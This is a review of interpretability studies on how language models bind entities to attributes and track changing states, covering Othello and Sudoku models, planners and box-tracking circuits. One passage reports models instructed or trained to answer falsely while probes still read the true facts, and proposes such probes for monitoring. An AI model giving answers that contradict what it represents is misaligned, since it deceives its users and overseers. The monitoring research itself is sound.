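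In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts of several sentences in which each entity has several attributes. One text says that Sean hails from Phoenix and resides in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. A single tag per person would not distinguish Jose's birthplace from his home. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Dai and colleagues found that the vector at each city encodes two numbers, one for the order in which the person was introduced and one for the order in which the relation was introduced. When the vectors are plotted along two directions, the cities form a grid, with Berlin in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

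To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers asked questions by example, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The question contains neither "lives" nor "resides", so the model can't match phrases and has to take the relation from Perm and the person from Jose. If the example is Phoenix, the answer is Austin, and moving the vector at "Phoenix" one step along the relation direction should favour Berlin. In all five sets of texts, such shifts lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer predicted from the grid. Disturbing the vectors within the grid's subspace reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in a random subspace had little or no effect.

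Two of their other results qualify the view that tags carry no content. Relations with similar meanings, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being", had similar positions in the subspace, so the relation number is mixed with information about the relation's meaning. And a subspace learned from one subject matter often worked poorly on another. Dai and colleagues fixed this by shifting the vectors, and they conclude that the grids have the same structure in different places. However, they computed a separate shift for each cell of the grid, which makes a good fit afterwards much less surprising.

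Some texts also give the same entity different attributes in different contexts, such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." An entity tag can't separate the two colours, since both belong to the cup. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested such texts on three small models from unrelated families and found a subspace of at most four dimensions that determines which colour the model gives. The subspace was trained on one kind of context but also worked for others, including beliefs, fictions and the past. According to Steele and colleagues, the model recomputes the context tag from the text when the tag is needed, rather than carrying it along as it reads.

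All these groups used texts made from templates, and Dai and colleagues point out that even their more natural versions came from another language model. They also don't know what determines which words get a number, or what happens when the same word is an attribute in one sentence and an entity in the next.

In the box texts that Prakash and colleagues used for the circuit, nobody moves anything, and in the stories each container is filled once. The tags therefore only have to hold facts that never change, a further restriction that matters more for problems in several steps. After "Put the watch into Box 1", the watch is the third object in the text but belongs with the second box, which already has a peach. A tag that records only order would not match the watch to its box, so the model must either give the watch a new tag when it reads the instruction or connect the two in some other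 way when it answers the question.

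## The view that models maintain a state of the problem

On the maintained-state view, a language model updates its representation of the situation as it reads. After each change, the vector at the latest token encodes the new situation, including facts that the last sentence did not mention and that no question has yet made relevant.

If models maintain a state of the problem, a probe should recover the current facts at any point in the text, and editing the encoded facts should change the model's output as a real change in the situation would. The best evidence comes from board games and puzzles, where every move changes the situation and researchers can compute the correct state.

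### Beakers and board games

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early case for this view in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They studied the text models BART (Facebook) and T5 (Google) on text adventure games and on the beaker texts that Kim and Schuster later criticised. If a chest in one of these games contains only a key and the player takes the key, the chest is empty, although this is never stated. They used a linear probe to label each statement about the situation, such as "the chest is open", as true, false or unknown.

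With T5, the probe got every statement right in 53.8 percent of the game situations but only 14.3 percent of the beaker situations. Predicting that nothing had changed since the start would have scored 9.7 percent on the games. General training on text mattered more than training on the games. The probe scored 38.9 percent on a T5 that had never been trained on the games, and 14.4 percent on a network trained only on the games.

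Li and colleagues also edited the state. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, the first ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the second with one to drain the second. They then copied the vectors at the description of the second beaker from the second text's run into the first's. After this edit, both beakers should be empty, which neither text describes. T5's next instruction suited two empty beakers 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two texts without the edit.

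This is good evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes. But the encoder in BART and T5 lets every token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the representation of a beaker's opening description can include a change that comes afterwards. In most current models, tokens can draw only on earlier ones, so a maintained state would have to be represented at later tokens.

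Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, found such a state in a model that reads only from left to right. They trained Othello-GPT, a small 8-layer transformer, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data listed only the squares played, such as A4 and H6, and included neither the board nor the rules.

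Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. Another version, trained without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions 0.02 percent of the time on games it had not seen, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

Li and colleagues used probes to read the colour of each square from Othello-GPT's activation vector at the latest move. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares in every layer, while small neural networks used as probes were wrong on as few as 1.7 percent. The neural-network probes were wrong on about a quarter of squares when applied to an untrained network, which suggests that they mostly depended on what Othello-GPT had computed, rather than computing the board themselves from a record of the moves. When the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output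 showed one disc in a different colour, the model predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

### Choosing the right variables

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes failed. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

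If a direction in the residual stream has a positive value for "mine" and a negative value for "yours", a positive value means a black disc when Black is about to move and a white disc one move later. A linear probe for black and white would have to reverse its sign after every move, which a fixed set of weights can't do. About half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 75 percent of the time. The linear probes for black and white had reached almost exactly this accuracy. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99 percent by the middle layers.

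The new description also made the board easier to edit. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream in each layer. They counted how many of the model's top predictions were wrong for the edited board. Errors fell from 2.7 per position without the edit to 0.10 with it. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per position.

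Othello-GPT also represents which discs the latest move has flipped, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't track a whole game by applying each move's flips to the previous board. The computation at one token can use the previous board only if a lower layer has already computed it at an earlier token. Each update would therefore need at least one more layer, and the model has only eight layers for a game of 60 moves. The same limit applies to models that follow a long series of swaps. Othello-GPT represents the current board after every move, but it must compute much of that board afresh from the list of moves. "Maintaining" a state can therefore mean having it available at every step without carrying it forward from the step before.

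From about the middle of the game, the model often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes first decoded the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may suffice once few squares are empty. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

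Later work has begun to show how OthelloGPT gets from the board to a move. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) predicted each neuron's activity from the board position, using short decision trees of yes-or-no questions. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Some of these neurons respond when a certain square becomes legal along a certain diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, switching off the neurons for one such pattern cut the probability of the move to below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The difference is large and specific to the pattern, but the move usually stayed fairly probable, so other components must also support it.

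Othello-GPT is one small model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each was trained both from scratch and from a version pretrained on ordinary text. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1 percent of each model's predictions were illegal. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Pretraining on text gave no clear advantage, and it often made the results worse when there was little game data.

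Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by looking for a linear map that turns one model's vectors into another's. The vectors matched closely, with up to 99 percent accuracy, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The result shows that very different networks arrive at similar solutions. But the vectors came from the last layer, which has to produce the list of legal moves, and two models that predict the same moves should have similar vectors there whether or not they represent a board. The editing experiments are still better evidence that a model uses a representation of the board.

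### A Sudoku model that represents the rules

The obvious variables were also the wrong ones in Sudoku. A solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The *candidates* for an empty cell are the digits that may still go there, and people often pencil them in.

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, tested whether an 8-layer transformer trained on the steps of a Sudoku solver tracked the candidate digits for empty cells. The best version of their method solved 94.21 percent of puzzles completely. They gave the model a partly filled grid and the position of an empty cell, then compared its highest-scoring digits with the same number of candidates from the solver. For example, if the solver's candidates were 2, 5 and 7 and the model's top three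 digits were 2, 5 and 8, the overlap was two thirds. The average overlap was 93 percent with 35 cells filled and 99 percent with 75 filled, even though the training data contained only correct digits and no candidate lists.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the model implicitly keeps track of candidates. But they named the cell before reading the scores, so the model could have computed the candidates at that moment. They also took the number of candidates from the solver, which makes a match easier. Testing whether a model has the candidates ready for every cell requires examining its activations before any cell is named.

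Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) did this in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained a transformer of the same size on solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each move is a single token that contains a row, a column and a digit, and a special marker separates the clues from the moves that follow. The solutions come from a solver that fills in forced digits first and otherwise guesses, going back when a guess fails. The trained model solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles. At the marker after the clues, the researchers tried three kinds of linear probe:

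| What the probes read | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| the digit in a given cell | 81 | 0.8 |
| whether a digit is a candidate for a given cell | 729 | 1.0 (layers 4 to 6) |
| whether a digit is present in a given row, column or box | 243 | 1.0 (from the middle layers on) |

The model's middle layers encode which digits are already in each row, column and box of the Sudoku grid. The rules of Sudoku apply to these groups rather than to individual cells.

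These facts are enough to determine the candidates. For a given cell and digit, let *r*, *c* and *b* be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column or box, and 0 if it is not. Then

digit is a candidate for an empty cell ⇔ *r* + *c* + *b* = 0

A linear probe can compute this by adding three values and checking whether the sum is below a threshold. These values don't determine what is in the cell. If the top left cell contains a 5, all three values for the digit 5 are 1. They are also all 1 if the top left cell is empty and there are 5s elsewhere in the first row, the first column and the top left box. This explains why the probes for candidates succeed while the probes for cell contents stop at 0.8. It also means the model needs further information to tell which cells are still empty.

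The directions of the candidate probes support this explanation. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the probes for the same digit in different cells by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If each candidate direction were the sum of a row, a column and a box direction, all perpendicular and equally long, the similarity would be 1/3 for two cells that share only a row, 2/3 for two that share a row and a box, and 0 for two unrelated cells. The measured averages in layer 6 were about 0.33, 0.65 and close to 0, so the 729 candidate directions are very nearly combinations of 243 simpler ones.

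### Editing the grid and following it through the solution

To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 grids and the next move in each, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. They ran the model before and after that move and copied only three things from the later run into the earlier one: the values that stand for "9 is in this row", "9 is in this column" and "9 is in this box". If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the earlier and later vectors and *w* is a probe direction of length 1, the edited vector is

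*x*₁′ = *x*₁ + Σ (*w*·*x*₂ − *w*·*x*₁) *w*

where the sum runs over the three directions. A model that uses this information should no longer want to place the 9. In about 99 percent of cases, its top prediction did change. Where the effect was strongest, in layer 4, the average score of the original move fell from 16.8 to −7.9. About three quarters of the new top predictions were legal moves on the original grid, which suggests that the edit had left the rest of the state intact.

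The 99 percent figure is less informative than it looks, because edits in the first three layers also changed the top prediction in at least 95 percent of cases. They did so even though probes from those layers don't carry over to later ones and the stable representation appears only in layer 4. The fall in score distinguishes the layers better, since it was 9 to 15 points in the first three and about 25 in layer 4. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they used only one patching procedure, and a comparison with equally large edits in random directions would make the case stronger.

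The most important result for the maintained-state view comes from tests made as the model fills in the grid. Kniazev and Fijalkow took the probes they had trained at the end of the clues and applied them without retraining after each later move. The share of fully correct readings fell steadily towards zero. A poorly fitting threshold can explain this fall even if the model keeps track of the grid. The probes learned their threshold on sparse grids, where many digits are still missing from each row, but near the end almost every row contains almost every digit.

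AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of a probe's scores. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen digit that is present than to one that is absent. In layers 4 to 7, the AUC stayed at about 1.0 from the first move to the last. The vector at the latest token therefore encodes the current grid after every move, using the same directions throughout.

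### From the rules to a digit

Several attention heads in the middle layers apply the rules. Each attends mainly to the clues in one region of the grid, such as a box or a group of three columns. If a column that the head covers already contains a digit, the head's output lowers the scores for placing that digit anywhere in the column; otherwise, it raises them.

Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of three such heads with its average over many puzzles and measured how the scores of illegal moves changed:

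| Region the head covers | Illegal moves in this region | Illegal moves in a comparable region |
|---|---|---|
| columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

When a region's head was removed, illegal moves became more likely in that region but not in the others, as one would expect if each head enforces the constraint in its own part of the grid. The heads collect information from the tokens of individual placements, which fits the argument from work on Othello that the model rebuilds much of its state from the record of moves.

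The final choice depends on the last feed-forward layer. The simplest forced move in Sudoku is a *naked single*, a cell with only one candidate left. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each activate only when a particular cell becomes a naked single. Every cell has at least one such neuron, and ten have two.

These neurons raise the scores of all nine digits in their cell by almost the same amount, so they don't determine which digit is chosen. This works because the earlier layers have already scored the right digit above the other eight in 98.77 percent of cases. In a hypothetical example, a cell has a score of 5 for the digit 7 and 1 for the digit 3, while the best move in another cell has a score of 6. Adding 3 to every score in the first cell gives 8 and 4, so the 7 keeps its four-point lead over the 3 and now also beats the move in the other cell.

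To test the neurons, the researchers took 1,000 grids with two naked singles and disabled the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The probability of the correct move there fell by 0.59. The score for the other naked single rose slightly, so the neurons affect only their own cell. Together, the heads and neurons almost completely explain how this model makes its most common kind of move, from the rules to the digit. It is not yet known how the heads come to attend to the right region or how the model handles guesses.

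### The objection from specialised training

Othello-GPT and the Sudoku model are small networks, each trained on a single task, so critics can object that they are weak evidence about language models in general. In these tasks, every token is a move, and the model can't predict the next one well without knowing the current board, so training rewards keeping a complete, current state at every token. In ordinary text, the next word seldom depends on a fact like the contents of Box 1, so a general model might do better to leave facts where they appear in the context and look them up when needed.

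Yuan and Søgaard trained some of their models on language first, but then trained them on Othello games too, so those models don't answer this objection. The results for BART and T5 answer it in part, since the ability came mainly from general text. But even for BART and T5, the probe missed at least one fact in almost half of the situations.

Stronger evidence from a general model comes from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their *propositional probes* read whole statements from the activations, such as "Carol lives in Italy". They used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, on texts that give the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. The method has two steps:

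1. Simple linear probes go through the tokens and find the names, countries, occupations and foods that the vectors encode.
2. For every country, occupation and food, the method picks the name whose binding tag matches best.

To compare tags, the researchers had to find the part of the vector that contains them. They moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a country, would together restore the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the bindings between people.

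Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. The score is the number of statements that appear in both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. Each text has six facts, so a list with five right and one wrong scores 5/7, or 0.71.

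| Text | Model's answers to questions | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| short stories, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Instructing the model to answer the opposite roughly halves the score of its answers, and training it on wrong answers reduces the score to zero, but the statements that probes read from its activations remain largely correct. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models often represent a text faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully, and suggest that such probes could help to monitor them. However, the probes got all six facts right in only 55 percent of the stories and 26 percent of the translations.

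A model that has to avoid the right answer probably needs to represent it, so it is not very surprising that the facts survive in these two cases. The experiment on gender bias is more revealing, because nobody told or trained the model to give wrong answers. One text says that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The CEO must therefore be a woman. Both the model's answers and the probes did worse on texts like this one, which go against stereotypes, but the drop was much smaller for the probes. So some of the bias arises when the model answers, and some probably arises earlier, when the model links the CEO to a gender.

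The objection about specialised training does not apply to these results. They support only part of the maintained-state view, because the facts in the texts, such as where people live and what jobs they have, never change. The model represents a situation in pieces spread over many tokens, and the probe combines them. Feng and colleagues name changes of state as a task for future work.

### Models that learn to plan

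In planning problems, actions change the state. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot arm has to build a given stack by moving one block at a time. It can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing lies on top of the block, so the legal actions depend on the current state. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open Google language model, on plans for Blocksworld and for Logistics, a problem about moving packages by plane. The plans listed the actions but not the states in between.

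After this training, the models solved nearly all new problems of the same size. Emami and colleagues then stopped the models partway through a plan, added each possible next action in turn, and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. Probes on the middle and later layers distinguished valid from invalid actions almost perfectly.

Facts about the state were harder to read. A probe for whether the arm is empty was nearly perfect, but probes for whether one block is on another and for where a package is did poorly. Emami and colleagues conclude that the models recover only part of the world model. They also note that the comparison may be flawed, because the arm is empty about half of the time while any given block is seldom on any other given block, and probes have fewer examples of rare facts to learn from.

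They also varied the training plans. One set contained efficient plans from a planning program, which they call optimal. Another contained *random walks*, in which each action is picked at random from the valid ones. A third contained random walks that never return to an earlier state and therefore get further from the start. The table gives two percentages. The first is the percentage of plans in which the model assigned a higher probability to every valid next action than to any invalid one. The second is the percentage of larger Blocksworld problems, with six blocks instead of three to five, in which the model reached the goal.

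| Training plans | Valid actions ranked first, Blocksworld | Valid actions ranked first, Logistics | Goal reached with six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| random walks | 80 | 82 | 0 |
| random walks without returns | 36 | 33 | 53 |
| optimal plans | 9 | 4 | 59 |

Training on optimal plans teaches a model to predict the best action, but not to give other valid actions a high probability. Random walks include many more of the actions that the rules allow. The probes could still separate valid from invalid actions in all three kinds of model, which means that the models trained on optimal plans encode this distinction even though their output probabilities do not reflect it. On larger problems, the probes still worked well for the models trained on random walks, although these models never reached a goal.

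Broader data therefore brought the models' outputs closer to the rules, but plain random walks didn't improve their planning on new problems. Emami and colleagues did not edit the activations, so we don't know whether the models use the information the probes read. Separate tests are needed to determine whether such partial knowledge forms a coherent world model.

### A test without training on the task

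The planners are general language models, but they were trained on tens of thousands of plans. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used models without training them on the task. The test stories come from bAbI, a set of simple texts in which people walk between rooms and pick up or drop objects. If Mary takes the football and goes to the kitchen, the football is in the kitchen too, although the sentence about her walk doesn't mention it.

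Liu ran the stories through Qwen2.5-7B and saved the vector at the full stop of each sentence. If the model keeps a complete state there, a simple probe should be able to read the location of every object after every sentence, but a linear probe was right only 42 percent of the time. Liu then trained a decoder that first determines where each person is and who holds each object, then carries these facts forward until a sentence changes them. On the same vectors, this decoder was right 98.1 percent of the time, and 97.3 percent when limited to the sentences up to that point.

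The vector after a sentence thus contains clear information about what that sentence changed, but a probe can read much less from it about everything else. Most of the memory was in the decoder. Using a small neural network as the probe didn't help much, as it located people correctly in only 50.9 percent of cases, compared with 98.7 percent once the decoder carried their locations forward. The result doesn't rule out a maintained state, because Liu read only one layer at one token per sentence, and the model could keep the other facts at the names of the people and objects.

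Specialised models for Othello and Sudoku have the whole board available after every move, while the evidence for general models covers fixed facts or parts of a changing state. A larger general model does not obviously do better. Even in Llama-3.1-70B, Tang and colleagues could not consistently read the contents of all seven boxes from the last token of a text about the boxes. They take this as evidence that models gather the facts only when a question requires them.

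## The view that models work out the state only when asked

According to the on-demand view, a language model that reads about seven boxes stores each fact where the text states it, without compiling a list of what each box contains. It combines the relevant facts only after a question identifies them. The model still does some work in advance, such as giving the peach and Box 1 a shared tag to store the fact that they go together. But after "Put the watch into Box 1", no vector represents the box's new contents until the model is asked about them.

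Waiting for the question would be efficient, since the question concerns only one of the seven boxes and training rewards a model for predicting the next token. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compares two explanations of why a model's activations are useful for tokens further ahead. The model may compute something specifically for later use, or what it computes for the next token may also help later. On ordinary text the second explanation fitted better, especially for smaller models, but advance computation became more important with scale, so the efficiency argument is weakest for the largest models.

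### Four hypotheses about the boxes

Tang and colleagues framed the disagreement as two pairs of competing hypotheses. H1 and H2 are about when the model combines the facts. H3 and H4 are about what happens at the last token, after the question has named a box.

| Hypothesis | What the model does | What probes at the last token should find |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | updates all boxes while it reads | the location of every object |
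| H2 | gathers the facts about one box when the question names it | the contents of that box only |
| H3 | applies the changes to that box one after another, layer by layer | earlier states of the box in earlier layers |
| H4 | combines the changes in parallel | earlier states less clearly than the final one, in the same layers |

Suppose Box 1 starts with the peach, then receives the watch and then the apple. Under H3, a probe for "only the peach" should work best in an early layer and a probe for all three objects in a later one. Under H4, probes for the earlier states should be most accurate in the same layers as the probe for the final state. They should still have some success because the earlier states share objects with the final one.

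In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all boxes correctly located fewer than 30 percent of the mentioned objects, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. The probes for the box in question reached nearly 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A third set of probes detected very accurately whether the text had mentioned an object. The last token therefore carries some information about the other boxes' objects, but that information isn't organised by box. A box's earlier states did not show up in earlier layers, however many operations had affected it. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar overall, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours H2 and H4.

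An updated list could still exist at an earlier token, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1". Tang and colleagues trained probes there too. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found only 29 percent of the objects in the box at that point, and 13 percent of the objects they predicted were actually there. At the final "the", the figures were 63 and 57 percent. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probes at the earlier tokens read only the last layer. Later tokens can't use that layer's output, so a model that stored a list for later use would have to store it in a lower layer. All these probes were also linear, and the work on Othello showed that linear probes can do badly when researchers choose the wrong variables.

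### Adding, removing and moving objects

If the model has no updated list, it must work out the right answer from the separate sentences in some other way. Tang and colleagues examined each kind of operation in turn.

For PUT, they used texts in which the box in question holds one object from the opening description and one added by a later sentence. They ran path patching twice, first tracking the score of the original object, then that of the added one. Both times, they found a chain of four groups of heads like the one Prakash and colleagues had found in texts without changes. The circuit for the description had 106 heads and the one for PUT had 118. The two circuits share many heads at the last token, where the model determines which position to attend to and retrieves the word, but few at the box numbers.

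Different heads can still perform the same function. Tang and colleagues replaced one group of heads at a time in each circuit with the corresponding group from the other. The exchange worked best for the heads that link an object to the box number in its own sentence, even though the two circuits share hardly any of them. At the last token, the same directions also carry the positions of both objects. The model thus links the watch to Box 1 in much the same way as it linked the peach, without changing the first link, and keeps the two facts separate until the question arrives.

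CodeLlama-13B's mistakes fit this account. Its first word was right in 91 percent of such texts, but it listed exactly the right objects in only about 19 percent. It usually named the objects from one of the two sentences and left out the rest, which makes sense if it has to find each fact separately.

REMOVE is harder to study because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared the score of "apple" at the end of a text with and without the sentence "Remove the apple from Box 0". Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the apple's much less, so the apple's score dropped relative to the others. An object's relative score also dropped, though by less, when it was removed from a box that the question did not mention.

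CodeLlama-13B seems to mark the object as removed without regard to which box it was removed from. This would explain why the object returns to the answer when researchers erase the removal signal at the object's own token, but not when they erase it at the box number. In longer texts, the signal at the box number faded with each further operation, while the signal at the object stayed strong. So the model encodes which box lost the object, at least for a while, but apparently doesn't use this information.

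The removal tags do not form a running record either. Tang and colleagues trained similar probes on the box number in the latest sentence to predict the status of every object mentioned so far, and these did little better than guessing. This result partly offsets the weakness of the last-layer test, since the same kind of probe had found the individual tags in early layers.

MOVE combines the two operations. In "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the model marks the apple as removed and links it to Box 1 at the second box number. Tang and colleagues don't resolve the conflict between the removal tag and the new link. If the tag fully suppressed the apple everywhere, the model could never name it as part of Box 1, so the link must be able to outweigh the tag.

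### Three predicted failures

In the standard box texts, a global removal tag does no harm. No two boxes hold the same kind of object, and PUT only introduces new ones, so a removed object is gone from the whole scene. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of text in which removing an object everywhere gives the wrong answer:

- **Removal from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", and the question is about Box 3.
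- **Objects with the same name.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the pill from Box 0 and asks about Box 3.
- **A re-introduced object.** The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it into Box 0 and asks about Box 0.

They wrote 300 texts of each kind. When the model wrongly left out the object, they erased the removal tag at the object's token and checked whether the model then included the object.

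| Test | Object wrongly left out, 13B | Object wrongly left out, 70B | Restored by erasing the tag, 13B | Restored by erasing the tag, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| objects with the same name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| re-introduced object | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The same-name test is the most convincing of the three. A text that removes a hat from a box without one contradicts itself, and a careful reader might suppose that the writer got the number wrong and the hat really is gone. A text with two pills in two boxes has no such contradiction, yet CodeLlama-13B left out the remaining pill more than half of the time. Erasing the tag restored it in almost three quarters of these cases, which links the mistake to the mechanism. The repair rates are for the layer that worked best, so they somewhat overstate the effect, and the 50 percent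 in the last row is based on only a handful of texts.

The failures are good evidence because Tang and colleagues predicted them from the model's activations, and the existing benchmark could not have revealed them. A model that kept a correct list for each box should not lose the second pill. Global removal also occurred in two models that were not trained on code, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, though not in Llama-2-7B.

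A sceptic can object that these models track objects badly. Excluding boxes that end up empty, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents 2 to 29 percent of the time, depending on the number of operations. Llama-3.1-70B did much better when the prompt included two worked examples, with 91 percent after one operation and 57 percent after seven. But Tang and colleagues probed for the state of the boxes without such examples, and Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was then only 26 to 56 percent. They tested H3 and H4 only on texts that the model answered correctly. However, they also report signs that worked examples change how some models handle removals, so a model may work differently with worked examples than it did when they probed it.

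### Following a swap

Swaps offer a separate test on models that answer correctly. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Each text then swaps the items in Boxes R and S, and the model is asked what Box R now contains. Gemma-2-9B always ranked the right object, the sock, above the other two.

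One way to get there is a *global update*, in which the model rewrites the links right after the swap, so that the sock now belongs to Box R. The alternative, which Oh and Demberg call *retrieval-conditioned rebinding*, leaves the original links as they are and applies the swap only when the model looks up the answer. If the three pairs have the binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, the swap amounts to a rule for changing the ID that the model looks for:

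ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

The question about Box R starts with ID 0. The rule turns this into 1, and the model fetches the object that has had ID 1 since the beginning, which is the sock.

Patching showed that information about the sock reaches the answer directly from the sock's original mention, in late layers. Information about the two boxes goes through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had made a global update, the information about the sock should instead have passed through the later mentions of the boxes.

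Oh and Demberg also compared patching the full stop after the swap sentence with patching the colon just before the answer. Patching the colon had the stronger effect, but this would be expected under either hypothesis, because everything the model needs for its answer has to reach that token. If the full stop held the complete new state, patching it should have changed the answers about all three boxes, but it affected only one. The full stop therefore seems to carry information about the swap rather than the complete new state, although that state could be spread over several tokens.

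Path patching then identified the heads involved. Oh and Demberg took the roles from the 2024 circuit as a guide and looked for five groups, which they describe as follows:

1. *Binding anchors* write the identity of the box into the residual stream.
2. *Swap position transmitters* pass this information along through the swap sentence.
3. *Position updaters* use it to attend to the box whose binding now applies.
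4. *Dereferencers*, at the colon, read the resulting binding ID.
5. *Answer retrievers*, also at the colon, use it to attend to the right object and raise its score.

After pruning, the circuit in Gemma-2-9B had 38 of the model's 672 heads. Its accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. The first group was empty and the second had a single head, so the model doesn't have separate heads for all five roles. Oh and Demberg suggest that the information about the box may already be in the residual stream.

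Oh and Demberg used a pointer test to check what each group of heads contributes. They took a second text that lists the box in question and its swap partner in the opposite order, so that its answer is the first object mentioned. They then copied only the attention patterns at the colon from this text into the original run, which changes the positions the heads attend to but not the information at those positions. If a head selects a place in the list, this should raise the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text. Copying the dereferencers' patterns raised that score by 6.79, far more than copying those of any other group.

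They also changed the binding IDs inside these heads, in the queries, the keys, or both. If the heads work by comparing IDs, changing only the queries or only the keys should redirect their attention, and changing both should cancel out. In the table, a positive number means attention moved towards the items with the other ID.

| Model | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
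|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves exactly as predicted. In the two Llama models, changing the query has little effect, and the effects of changing the query and the keys together don't cancel out, so the keys seem to carry most of the binding information. Gemma-3-12B follows the predicted pattern, but the effects are small, so the evidence for a difference between the two families comes mainly from Gemma-2-9B. All four models have a small circuit that can answer questions about a swap, but they do not all match IDs in the same way.

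### What the question contributes

On this view, a question should supply an address, meaning the location of the relevant content in the text, and the text should supply the content. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, isolated such an address in lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Zhou took the vector at the last token for a question about the second fact, subtracted the vector for a question about the first, and averaged the difference over many lists. Adding this average to the vector for a question about Petra in a new list should make the model answer "amaranth".

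Across all pairs of places in the list, additions of this kind produced the predicted answer in 84 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 36 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding random directions of the same length almost never did. When Zhou computed the difference from the questions without the facts, it had no effect on the answer. The model therefore uses both the question and the facts to form the address. Nothing changes in these lists, so the experiment supports the retrieval step but not the claim about updates.

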